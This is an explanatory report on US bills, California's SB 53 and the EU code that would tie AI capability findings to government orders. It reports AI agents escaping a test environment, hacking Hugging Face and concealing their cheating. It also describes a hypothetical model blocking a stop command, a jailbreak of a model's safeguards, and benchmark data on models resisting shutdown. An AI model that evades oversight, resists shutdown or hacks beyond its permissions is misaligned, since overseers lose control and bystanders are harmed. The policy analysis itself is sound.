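# Dangerous-capability tests as triggers for government action on AI: shutdown resistance, unauthorised cyberattacks and signs of superintelligence

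## What it means for a capability test to trigger government action

A capability trigger is a rule under which a finding about what an artificial intelligence (AI) system can do, or does, leads to government action. The action can range from requiring a report to ordering that the system be switched off. Most such rules are still proposals. Members of the US Congress proposed several in 2025 and 2026, but Congress had enacted none of them by late 2026.

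The plainest example of a capability triggering government action is in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a bill that Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, announced on 3 September 2026 and were about to introduce. Its one-page summary proposes a new federal agency that would monitor the most capable AI systems and supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities "like subverting shutdown commands or conducting unauthorized cyberattacks". The first of these is usually called shutdown resistance, which means that a model prevents, delays or evades an instruction to stop it. An unauthorised cyber operation is access to, or interference with, a computer system without its owner's permission. The agency would also supervise the destruction of any artificial superintelligence. That term normally means AI beyond human ability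 in nearly all fields, but the sponsors' definition also includes systems that only match people.

The line treats a dangerous capability rather like asbestos, which an inspector finds, someone removes, and the inspector then checks for again. But Sanders and Casar don't name a test for finding the capability, a level at which the agency would step in, or a condition for declaring the capability gone. A one-page summary can't be expected to include all that, but this one includes enough to show what a working rule would need.

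### The steps from a test to an order

Any rule of this kind has to settle seven questions. An agency or a court will later have to settle any that the legislature leaves open.

1. Which models the rule covers. Legislators usually aim at frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems, and pick them out with a coverage threshold: an amount of computing power, cost or company revenue above which the law applies.
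2. Which capability matters, in words precise enough that two officials reading them would look for the same thing.
3. A test. A dangerous-capability evaluation is a structured test of whether a model can do something that could cause severe harm.
4. A capability threshold, the level of ability that requires a response. Writing a snippet of attack code and breaking into a defended company network without help are both "cyber capabilities", and few people would want the same response to each.
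5. An official finding. Companies, contractors and academics can all run tests, but someone with legal authority has to declare that a result meets the threshold.
6. An order to restrict the model, suspend it, alter it or destroy it.
7. A condition for lifting the order.

The bill, which fills in some of these steps, followed on 23 September 2026. It is pending and had no number when its sponsors unveiled it. As Stan reported in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (2026), it would pause work on advanced AI, defined as systems whose training took 10^25 or more computing operations. The pause would end once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Neither the threshold for coverage nor the condition for lifting the pause depends on what any particular model can do.

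The sponsors' own papers disagree about what the order would require. Under the summary, the agency would have shutdown resistance removed. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, a press release from the same day, puts systems with that ability under the outright ban. A developer whose model resists shutdown would therefore either have to make a supervised repair or have built something illegal, under a scheme with prison terms of up to 20 years, depending on which paper is followed.

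A rival proposal, the AI Kill Switch Act, deals mostly with the order the government could give. Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it in July 2026, and it is also pending. According to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*, the Department of Homeland Security could order a company to shut down or limit a model in certain emergencies, and a company that failed to comply would face penalties of up to $20 million a day. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, part of that department, would determine which companies, models and incidents the law covers.

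The US government has already gone through much of this sequence once, without a capability law to guide it. In June 2026 the Commerce Department placed export controls on two new models from the AI company Anthropic, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic, quoted by Roll Call, said the government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and could then get the model to identify security flaws and demonstrate how to exploit them. The order restricted access only for foreign nationals, but Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. The department lifted the controls later that month. The episode had a product, a capability, a test of sorts run by another company, and an order. It is harder to find a stated threshold, or a stated reason why the models were acceptable at the end of June but not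 earlier in the month.

The same episode shows why the word "removal" can mislead. Fable 5's safeguards had suppressed an ability, meaning that the model still had it but did not normally show it, and the Amazon researchers brought it out again. Removal would mean that the model no longer had the ability.

A model's success on a capability test depends on elicitation, which is the testers' effort to bring out its full ability using tools, prompts, time and training. A model may fail at a task when simply asked to do it but pass after skilled testers spend a week equipping it, so a finding that a model "cannot" do something is only as reliable as the testers' attempt to elicit that ability.

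### Capability, propensity and incident

A trigger can be based on what a system can do, what it tends to do, or what it has done. For example, some places ban powerful dog breeds however gentle the individual animal, which is a rule about capability. An animal shelter that tests how a dog reacts when a stranger reaches for its food bowl is measuring propensity, or how often the dog bites when it has the chance. A court that orders an owner to muzzle a dog because it bit the postman is responding to an incident.

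The difference between capability, propensity and incident triggers matters more for AI than the drafting of the bills suggests, because each calls for different evidence and a different remedy. A capability rule can apply before anyone gets hurt, but it also covers models that would never misbehave, including ones that security firms want because they are good at finding flaws. Propensity is closer to what people fear, but it is a rate, and a rate measured under one set of instructions may not hold under another. An incident takes the least science to establish, but a rule based on one applies only after someone has been harmed.

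Both examples in the Sanders–Casar summary are hard to classify as capabilities. Getting around a shutdown command may take only ordinary skill, and the worry is that a model would use it. "Unauthorized" describes the circumstances of an attack, since a technique that is a crime against one company is a paid service to another that has asked for its defences to be tested. It is hard to see how a developer could remove a model's ability to attack without permission while keeping its ability to attack with permission. An agency enforcing that distinction would have to either require developers to remove the whole skill, including its defensive uses, or accept that it was regulating conduct rather than capability.

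A more basic objection is that the model may be the wrong thing to focus on. *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), a study from the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, calls capabilities and propensities the "intrinsic" factors in a loss of control, but sets them aside because researchers do not yet understand well enough how they contribute. Its practical advice covers where an organisation deploys the system, what resources the system can reach, and what it has permission to do with them. On that view, a government would achieve more by limiting access and permissions than by measuring skills. The advice seems sound, and an agency could follow much of it now. But it helps less once a model is capable enough to get past those limits, which is the case the bills' sponsors have in mind.

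Legislators now write the term "loss of control" into law without agreeing on what it means. Broadly, it means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. Stix and colleagues found that some definitions require that there be no clear path back to control, while the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI does not necessarily imply that the loss is irreversible. Stix and colleagues propose three degrees. A "deviation" causes some harm and is fairly easy to contain, a "bounded" loss does great damage and is hard to contain, and a "strict" loss is permanent and as severe as human extinction. If every deviation triggered government action, governments would have to act often, but if only a strict loss did, it would be too late for anyone to act.

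### Voluntary thresholds and red lines

AI companies were the first to tie fixed responses to measured abilities. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI followed with a first version of its Preparedness Framework that December. Under both, if a model reaches a given level of ability, for instance at helping someone make a biological weapon, the company must have specified safeguards in place before it goes further. The company sets the threshold, runs or commissions the test, and judges the result. By late 2026 most leading developers had such policies, and each company could still revise its own.

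Scientists tried to draw lines that would not depend on any one company. In March 2024 a group of Chinese and Western researchers, including Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Andrew Yao, met in Beijing and signed a non-binding statement with five red lines. No AI system should copy or improve itself without human approval, seek undue power, help people build weapons of mass destruction, carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks on its own, or mislead its makers about its ability to do any of these things. Casar later described similar behaviours as signs of approaching superintelligence that the 2026 bill would prohibit. He listed help with designing nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans, and a system's modification of its own functions, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

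In May 2024, two months after Beijing, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. They promised to set thresholds at which a severe risk would become intolerable, to publish how they would stay below them, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not. This was the furthest the voluntary approach went, and it partly worked. Several companies published frameworks around the deadline, a summit in Paris in February 2025. But the signatories assigned no outside body to check whether a company had exceeded its own thresholds, and there was no penalty for exceeding them.

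The Global Call for AI Red Lines asked governments to supply both. Campaigners launched it at the United Nations General Assembly in September 2025, seeking an international agreement, "with robust enforcement mechanisms", by the end of 2026. More than 300 prominent figures and 90 organisations have since signed. The organisers define a red line as a prohibition on an AI use or behaviour too dangerous to permit under any circumstances. Their examples of uses include delegating nuclear launch authority to an AI system, and their examples of behaviours include the uncontrolled release of AI agents able to disrupt critical infrastructure. They endorse none of these examples, though, and leave the hard work of defining the red lines to later talks between scientists and diplomats, which made the call easier to sign.

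The deadline falls at the end of December 2026, and by the autumn governments had agreed nothing that came close to meeting it. In September the UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, was still calling for common safety limits and independent verification, as Arete News reported in *U.N. rights chief pushes AI ‘red lines’* (2026). On 23 September the Security Council held its first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, where the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, warned that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) lists a narrow deal between the United States and China on AI incidents among that week's developments. Such an agreement is useful, but it addresses events after they happen, and the signatories had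 asked for limits in advance.

### Why legislators turned to law in 2026

The proposals followed an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and hacked another AI company, Hugging Face. Lieu and Moran introduced their bill within days. Sanders and Casar cited the incident in their own announcement, as Axios noted in *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026).

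The sponsors' argument against relying on the companies predated the incident and drew on the companies' own promises. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders said that Meta had promised in 2025 to "stop development", and OpenAI to "halt further development", if their systems advanced beyond their ability to operate them safely. Anthropic had made a similar commitment in 2023. The sponsors believed that none of the three had taken meaningful steps to keep these commitments.

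The sponsors do not show that any company broke its promise. The companies promised to stop only if their models crossed the capability threshold without adequate safeguards. A stronger objection is that each company decided for itself whether that had happened, and outsiders had little means of checking. Casar told reporters that letting firms work to their own risk tolerance "is not how this works in any other industry", Roll Call reported. A legal threshold would give that decision to someone with less to lose from stopping, but it would not make the underlying test more accurate.

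Some law already applies. California's Senate Bill 53, enacted in 2025, counts loss of control among the critical safety incidents that developers must identify, respond to and report. Under the European code of practice, companies assess and mitigate loss of control as a systemic risk. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, said American law did not guarantee that the companies building the most powerful models "can actually shut a system down".

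Steinhauser praised the Kill Switch Act for closing that gap but did not endorse the Sanders–Casar ban, saying that a more measured approach was necessary. On the day Sanders and Casar announced their bill, Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced a less coercive one, the Stop Rogue AI Act, which would have a federal standards body publish guidelines for deploying AI agents safely. Common Dreams pointed out that those guidelines would be voluntary. The think tank ITIF (2026) opposed the ban, calling a ban on advances in AI "a profound mistake" that would deprive American families of medical breakthroughs and lower prices.

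The ban also had supporters inside the industry, including a researcher on OpenAI's safety team and an engineer at Google DeepMind who was speaking for himself. But in September the Associated Press judged that the bill faced long odds in a Republican-controlled Congress that had struggled to agree on far less sweeping rules (*‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''*, Fortune, 2026).

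## How bills and laws define the dangerous capabilities

The full text of the Sanders–Casar bill, S. 5493, is now public and is broader than the one-page summary suggested. *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), a critical opinion piece by Del Schlangen in Reason, quotes the bill's central definition of a "superintelligence precursor characteristic" as any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence. The bill lists six and would ban anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system that displays any of them, including systems that a company uses only in-house.

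Schlangen names two of the six: the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research, and the ability to get around restrictions and hack into computers. Roll Call had earlier reported three others: weapons design, deception and self-modification. Shutdown resistance is not among these five, although Sanders and Casar singled it out in the papers they issued in September. Unless it is the sixth, a prosecutor would have to argue that it "could lead to" superintelligence, or that a model that disables its own stop command has modified its own functions. The bill punishes reckless violations as well as deliberate ones, and American courts tend to read unclear criminal statutes in the defendant's favour, so sponsors who want to outlaw shutdown resistance would do better to name it.

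Schlangen's main complaint is that the bill would outlaw models already in use. This seems right, because the sponsors said when they introduced it that today's models "can circumvent restrictions to hack into computers" and "can automate research to build smarter AI", and both are listed traits. Sanders and Casar may not see this as a defect, since they want to halt advanced development anyway, but it would be a problem for an agency enforcing the ban. The bill prohibits displaying a trait without setting a level, so the ban would apply equally to a model that finds one known flaw in a practice exercise and a model that can break into a bank. "Greatly accelerate" comes closest to setting a level, but people could argue at length about how much acceleration qualifies. In November Casar suggested a "skinny bill" aimed only at AI that builds better AI. S. 5493 mentions this capability once,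 as "recursive self-improvement", and doesn't define it.

### The competing definitions

Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, had proposed a much milder bill a year earlier. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938) would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy and require developers of the largest models to take part. It went to the Senate commerce committee, and the bill tracker LegisLetter's *S. 2938* showed no floor debate by June 2026.

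Two House proposals followed in July 2026, but Congress has passed neither. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), the Lieu–Moran bill, defines the incidents that would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown. Under the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), from Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, licensed outside organisations would assess the biggest developers, and the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk.

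Only California and the European Union have rules in effect. California's SB 53 is binding law, and the legal database Counsel Stack reproduces its definitions. The EU's code of practice is voluntary, but companies sign it to show that they comply with the binding duties in the EU AI Act. Hamza Chaudhry wrote the newest text, the *AI Threat Prevention Act*, for the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group that published it on 4 December 2026. According to the institute's summary, the act would require independent safety testing before anyone uses or deploys the systems it covers, and would ban "the most dangerous ones outright".

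| Text | Status in December 2026 | Models covered | Wording that matters | Turns on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493) | Pending in Congress | For the pause, training of 10^25 operations or more | Bill: a ban on any system with one of six "precursor" traits. Summary: supervised removal of abilities such as shutdown resistance | Capability |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938) | Pending in a Senate committee | Training of more than 10^26 operations | Any departure from operators' instructions or rules is a loss-of-control scenario | Propensity for the tests; participation for permission to deploy |
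| AI Kill Switch Act | Pending in the House | Computing worth more than $100 million | Interference with shutdown, concealment, loss of control, or at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage, all outside testing | Incident |
| FRONTIER Act | Proposed in the House; text of 22 July 2026 | Training of more than 10^26 operations | A material risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | Expected harm for orders; incident for reports |
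| California's SB 53 | In force | Training of more than 10^26 operations | The same level of harm; loss of control counts as an incident only if it kills or injures | Expected harm for company plans; incident for reports |
| EU code of practice | In effect for companies that signed | Models with systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 operations | Loss of control and cyber offence are risks that companies must assess | Capability and propensity |
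| AI Threat Prevention Act | An advocacy group's proposal | No threshold in the published summary | Independent testing before use; a ban on the most dangerous systems | Capability, as shown by tests |

Some of the incident and harm laws do use measured abilities, but indirectly. The FRONTIER Act would require a large developer to publish the thresholds it uses to judge whether a model "has a capability that could pose a catastrophic risk", and to follow what it publishes. In effect, Obernolte's bill would make companies' voluntary policies enforceable while letting each company choose its own thresholds. Similarly, signatories to the EU code define their own risk tiers, mainly by what a model can do. Neither text sets an official capability threshold for shutdown resistance or hacking.

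### A blocked shutdown command in a laboratory

Suppose a large company is testing its newest model before release. While the model is halfway through a task, the testers send it a command to stop. The model interferes with the command and finishes the task, and the testers then cut the power. The incident hurts nobody and affects no outside system, and the model is big enough for all these laws to cover it.

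The model's conduct is a loss-of-control scenario under S. 2938. The bill lists seven kinds, any one of which is enough, and the conduct fits at least three: the model acted contrary to its instructions, deviated from its operators' rules and subverted a shutdown mechanism. Only the last kind mentions harm. The list is broad enough to cover a chatbot that answers in French after its operator specified English.

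If a model failed the tests under S. 2938, the Department of Energy would record the result, give the company a formal report and use the data in a plan it must send to Congress within 360 days. The company could still release the model immediately. The bill bars deployment only if a developer refuses to take part or withholds material that the department requests, such as code, training data or the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts). A developer that withheld such material could therefore not deploy even a harmless model. Violations carry a fine of at least $1 million a day.

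Hawley and Blumenthal can reasonably argue that their bill exists to collect evidence before Congress decides what to ban. A wide definition does little damage when it is used only to sort data. It becomes risky when another law uses it as grounds for an order, and the Kill Switch Act has already borrowed part of it. In that act, Lieu and Moran kept the phrases about altering safety rules and subverting shutdown, but narrowed the definition to a model pursuing a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. Their list includes disobedience only in critical infrastructure "or another high-stakes context".

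In ordinary use, the same model would immediately trigger the Kill Switch Act. The first covered incident is "Sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut down" a covered technology, and no harm is required. Read literally, this includes sabotage by a person, such as an engineer who blocks the command. But every covered incident must happen outside "red-teaming or other structured testing" (red-teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses). The laboratory result is therefore not a covered incident, and the government could not issue an emergency order based on it.

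A bad test result could still matter under another part of the bill. The Secretary of Homeland Security would have to consider requiring companies to build a graduated set of responses, from slowing a model down to disabling a capability, for use when "there is evidence of a credible risk of a covered incident". A model blocking its off switch in a realistic test would be about the strongest evidence of this kind. If the department wrote the rule that way, a bad result would lead to action, but by the company under a standing rule.

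California's SB 53 treats the case more leniently, because the blocked command doesn't meet either of two relevant definitions of a critical safety incident. Loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring can also count, but not in "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior".

The FRONTIER Act copies most of California's list but drops the words about injury, so "loss of control of such model" counts as an incident by itself. The developer must report it within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it has happened. The exclusion for evaluations applies only to deception, so a loss of control during a test is reportable. Neither law defines "loss of control", though. The company would argue that its testers never lost control, because the model stopped when they shut it down. On the scale that Stix and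 colleagues proposed, the event would be at most a "deviation", the mildest of three degrees, and Obernolte's text does not specify which degree counts.

The EU code comes closer to a usable definition. It describes the risk as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The word "reliably" matters because a stop command that works 97 times in 100 is not reliable. A signatory would have to include the laboratory result in its assessment of the model and decide whether the remaining risk was acceptable. Incident reporting is less well defined. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* points out that the Act defines a "serious incident" only for AI systems, meaning finished products, and not for the general-purpose models inside them.

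A test like this would be most useful for the two proposals that contain an outright ban, but they are also the least clear about how to treat the result. S. 5493 prohibits development and possession, so keeping the model inside the laboratory would not protect the company. Whether the ban applied would depend on whether the model's conduct fits a listed trait and whether one display in one test is enough. The Future of Life Institute cites AI's tendency to evade human controls as a reason for its act, so its independent testers would presumably look for this behaviour. The institute's summary does not specify whether a model that failed would need repair or would be banned as one of the most dangerous systems.

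### When a test stops being a test

Leaving test results out of a list of incidents makes sense because testers try to provoke bad behaviour. If each success counted against the developer, the company that tested most thoroughly would have the worst record, and developers could most easily avoid trouble by not testing.

The Kill Switch Act excludes more behaviour seen in testing than California's SB 53 does. SB 53 excludes only deception, and only in an evaluation designed to elicit it, so a model that unexpectedly deceived its developers during a routine coding test could still be reportable. The Kill Switch Act would exclude the same event because a coding test is also structured testing.

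A model that escapes its test environment is a harder problem. The July incident began in a safety exercise, and Axios reported that more than a thousand OpenAI agents searched Hugging Face's systems for answers to their assignment. The bill followed so soon afterwards that one would expect it to cover the incident, but a company's lawyers could make a reasonable case that it does not.

They would point out that the exercise was still running. The agents broke into Hugging Face to finish it, so the break-in happened during structured testing. The bill defines red-teaming as structured testing that takes place in a controlled environment, simulates real-world conditions and uses adversarial methods. They would argue that "other structured testing" must therefore lack at least one of those features, which could be the controlled environment, so losing containment would not end the exclusion.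 They could add that a company may run fewer of the realistic tests that reveal whether a model will try to escape if an escape exposes it to emergency orders and fines.

The government would answer that Hugging Face had not agreed to take part in any test, and that the agents got into real servers. "Other structured testing" more naturally means ordinary measurement, such as a maths exam, which is controlled but not adversarial. The wider reading would also be easy to abuse, since a company could call months of internal use an evaluation and claim that the exclusion covered every mishap.

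The government has the stronger argument. The exclusion is meant to protect what developers learn from contained failures, and a failure that reaches a bystander's computers is not contained. But the text does not require this reading, and a company facing the bill's daily fines would have good reason to dispute it. Adding a sentence that ends the exclusion once a model's actions reach a person or system outside the test would settle the matter. It would also cover tests that were never properly contained.

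Even if the exclusion did not apply, the government would need to match the July events to an item on the list of covered incidents, which does not include hacking. The damage clause requires 10 deaths or $100 million in damage. The loss-of-control clause requires a goal that OpenAI did not intend, but the agents were arguably using forbidden means to pursue the goal OpenAI had set. Concealment fits best, because Axios reported that the agents tried to hide their cheating and coordination, and hiding an action from a monitoring mechanism is a covered incident whether or not it does harm.

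The 15-day reporting deadline is another weakness, because it would start only when a company becomes aware of an incident. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders said OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover the breach. With a similar delay, the department might not learn of a rogue system until about a month after it escaped.

### How much harm, and how likely

The FRONTIER Act defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user. California's definition is nearly identical,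 but it omits cyber weapons and requires the assistance to be "expert-level", whereas the FRONTIER Act requires that it not be publicly available.

These numbers apply to a possible event, so officials need not wait for 50 casualties. But they do need to show how a test result could lead to a disaster of that size. In the case of the blocked shutdown command, the Secretary of Commerce would have to show that the model might resist in real use as it did in the laboratory, that it would have access to something dangerous at the time, that it would be doing harm when someone tried to stop it, and that nobody could stop it another way before the damage passed the threshold. Each step may be plausible, but a company's lawyers can challenge each one separately.

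Such a demanding test keeps the government from suspending a useful product over a laboratory curiosity. Models do many strange things under test, and most of them would hurt nobody. But shutdown resistance is dangerous mainly in combination with something else, as a faulty fire door is dangerous when there is a fire, so an estimate of the harm it would cause alone would miss the danger. Any legislator who wants shutdown resistance to count for much under a harm-based law should provide for it separately, as the Kill Switch Act does.

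Obernolte's bill may require less urgency than it appears to. It lets the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model over an "imminent catastrophic risk", which it defines as a "present or impending" catastrophic risk. But a risk can be present today even if the disaster itself would be years away. On that reading, a small but material chance of disaster in five years would qualify as imminent. A court would probably insist that "imminent" add some further requirement, but the definition offers little guidance on what.

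The standard for the outside assessors is looser still in one respect, because they would judge whether a developer has reduced the risk enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh it. A model with a real chance of killing thousands could pass if the developer made a convincing case for the medicines it would discover. Regulators routinely and properly weigh risks against benefits, but the benefits of a frontier model are easy to exaggerate and hard to check, and the developer will know far more about them than the assessor.

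Most of these definitions do not cover ordinary hacking. If a model broke into a small firm's server without permission and the clean-up cost $200,000, the damage would be far below the $100 million set by the Kill Switch Act and the $1 billion set by the FRONTIER Act. SB 53 would not count it as a catastrophe either. S. 2938 has no separate entry for hacking, but its definition of loss of control is so broad that it would include an intrusion against the operator's instructions. Of the texts before Congress, only S. 5493 makes hacking ability itself a ground for action. Even a large attack might be hard to fit under the FRONTIER Act, which counts damage to property and excludes falls in share prices. For example, an outage that cost airlines $2 billion in cancelled flights would arguably not damage any property.

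### Which models the definitions reach

These definitions apply only to models that reach a coverage threshold. S. 2938, the FRONTIER Act and SB 53 all set that threshold at 10^26 operations of training compute, which legislators chose to cover frontier models and exempt all others.

A threshold of 10^26 operations may no longer capture all frontier models. In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most of the Claude models the company had released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used no more than that. A post on the forum LessWrong, *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), pointed out that many of them used "considerably less". An Anthropic employee clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model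 practises tasks and receives feedback. SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act both count later training towards the total, but because Anthropic's figure already includes reinforcement learning, counting it does not push these models over the threshold.

A law aimed at the frontier that misses most of one leading company's releases in a year has a serious gap, and better training methods will probably widen it. But the disclosure does not show that every leading model escapes the law, and it does not cover other developers. Another LessWrong user, Vladimir Nesov, guessed that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, used more than 10^26 operations, which is consistent with what the company said.

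Researchers had been worrying about the opposite problem, that too many models would cross the threshold. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that between 103 and 306 models would exceed the EU's 10^25 threshold by the end of 2028. The research group Epoch AI likewise concluded that regulators would have to handle many qualifying models or keep raising the threshold. Both problems can occur at once because compute is a rough guide to ability. As computing gets cheaper, more models cross any fixed threshold, including many unremarkable ones, and as methods improve, more capable models stay below it.

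The FRONTIER Act allows for only one of these failures. An Under Secretary of Commerce would have to consider "advances in algorithmic and hardware efficiency" when setting the compute threshold, and review it at least every two years. Better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold, since they let a developer get the same ability from less computing, but the bill lets the Under Secretary only raise it. The revenue and spending thresholds don't solve this problem, because they apply only to a company that has already trained, or begun to train, a model above the compute threshold. A developer could earn $20 billion a year from efficient models that stay below the compute threshold and not count as a "frontier developer".

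S. 2938 would let the Secretary of Energy propose a broader or narrower definition, but it would take effect only if Congress enacted a joint resolution approving it, which is not much quicker than passing a new law.

The other bills set their thresholds in operations, but the Kill Switch Act covers a system if the computing used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at market prices for cloud computing. Suppose a rented chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour. Then $100 million buys 50 million hours (1.8 × 10^11 seconds), or about 7 × 10^25 operations, which is a little under the threshold in the other bills. If the rental price halves, the same money buys twice as many operations, and the threshold rises to about 1.4 × 10^26 without any change to the bill. The bill partly makes up for this by requiring the Secretary of Homeland Security to update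 the definition every year and to consider what the models can do.

The same bill also has a gap in its definition of a covered entity. A company qualifies only if it makes "such technology" available to outsiders and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. If "such technology" means a particular model, a model still in the laboratory has no customers or revenue, and one released this spring earned nothing last year. The newest and least understood models would then be exempt until the year after they earned $500 million. Lieu and Moran surely meant all of a company's covered models taken together, and the department could fix this in its first annual update, but the current wording allows the narrower reading.

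The Sanders–Casar threshold of 10^25 operations is ten times lower than the threshold in the other congressional bills that count operations. Stan reported that any company building or selling such systems would need a federal charter once the pause ended, and *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) described a requirement for federal approval before deployment. A Claude-sized model would be much less likely to fall below a threshold of 10^25, though that threshold would also cover many models that nobody fears. Schlangen describes the separate ban on precursor traits as covering any system that shows one. If that ban has no compute threshold, no model with such a trait would escape the law by using too little compute, and a university group with a modest model that was good at hacking would face the same criminal law as OpenAI.

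Some in the industry would replace compute with a measure of the model itself. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in November 2026 that companies adopt "common limits" based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. Companies would not cross each limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Loss has an advantage over compute because it reflects gains from more efficient training methods. Kaplan welcomed the idea but warned that loss does not capture the effects of reinforcement learning, the stage that teaches a model to write code and solve problems. A regulator who relied on loss alone would therefore treat two models with the same loss alike, even if one were much better at breaking into networks.

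The EU has the most sensible arrangement now in force. Under the AI Act, a model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to have high-impact capabilities, and the European Commission can also designate a model below that threshold if it judges the model equally capable. Officials can therefore use compute to choose which models to examine first, then base the final decision on capability. However, the Commission can only designate a model it knows something about, and a developer below the threshold does not have to run the tests that would bring its model to the Commission's attention.

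## Testing whether a model resists being shut down

"Shutdown capability" can mean an operator's technical ability to stop a system, or a model's ability or tendency to prevent a shutdown. The AI Kill Switch Act, still pending in the House, would require companies to maintain the operator's ability to stop the system. Sanders and Casar want developers to remove the model's ability to prevent a shutdown. An inspector could test the operator's ability with a drill, ordering a shutdown and timing how long the output takes to stop. Testing whether a model resists takes many trials, because the same model may stop in one run and continue in the next.

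### Whether the operator can stop the system

Lieu's bill, as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, would require a large AI company to be able to stop a model's inference (the computing that produces its output), cut off its users, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the model down. After an emergency order, the company would confirm that it had complied, and the Department of Homeland Security would verify this through audits, system records or an on-site inspection. The bill's only deadline is "as soon as practicable". It does not require a drill before an emergency, though the department could probably require one when it writes the detailed rules.

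Such a drill could test a figure from OpenAI's *Control Room* (2026), which describes a central system that halts a research model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop the job. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署AI“控制室”* (2026), explains the delay. Once the monitoring system has flagged a job, the software that runs the model checks the job's permission the next time the job asks for output, and refuses. But that software temporarily stores earlier permissions, and these can take up to 35 seconds to update. If Control Room fails or someone tampers with it, all the jobs it covers lose permission and stop getting output from the models until it is working again.

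The best feature of this design is that it can cut off a model's computing without the model's cooperation. But the 35 seconds start only when a person or a monitor triggers the cutoff, and OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover the July breach at Hugging Face. Control Room covers OpenAI's frontier research jobs, while the company's public products have separate emergency arrangements. A switch of this kind also can't undo what an agent has already done or stop a copy of the model running on someone else's computers, including copies people download when a developer publishes a model's weights.

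### How current models respond

*ShutdownMod* (October 2026) is the largest recent test of whether AI agents obey a request to stop. Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) took recordings of agents at work, cut each one off partway, inserted a request to stop, and had a model respond as if it had been doing the job. They used 50 tasks from each of three collections: SWE-bench Verified (bugs in real software projects), Terminal-Bench 2 (jobs done by typing commands) and SWE-chat (recorded sessions between developers and coding agents). Each of seven models faced six versions of the request at ten points in each task, for 63,000 trials. The model could stop, postpone, refuse, or first check a digital signature to confirm that the request came from its real operator.

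Most of the models nearly always stopped. The overall failure rate was 0.8% on SWE-bench, 1.4% on SWE-chat and 3.6% on Terminal-Bench. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 stayed at or below 0.3% on all three. The highest rate was 11.7%, for Qwen 3.8 27B, a small model that anyone can download.

These results owe a good deal to the signature. In a smaller set of trials, Biyani and colleagues sent the same requests as plain text, with no way to check who had sent them. They also hid stop requests in files that the agents read during their work, where the correct response is to ignore them. The Terminal-Bench results were:

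| Model | Failed to stop, signature available | Failed to stop, no signature | Stopped for a hidden request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

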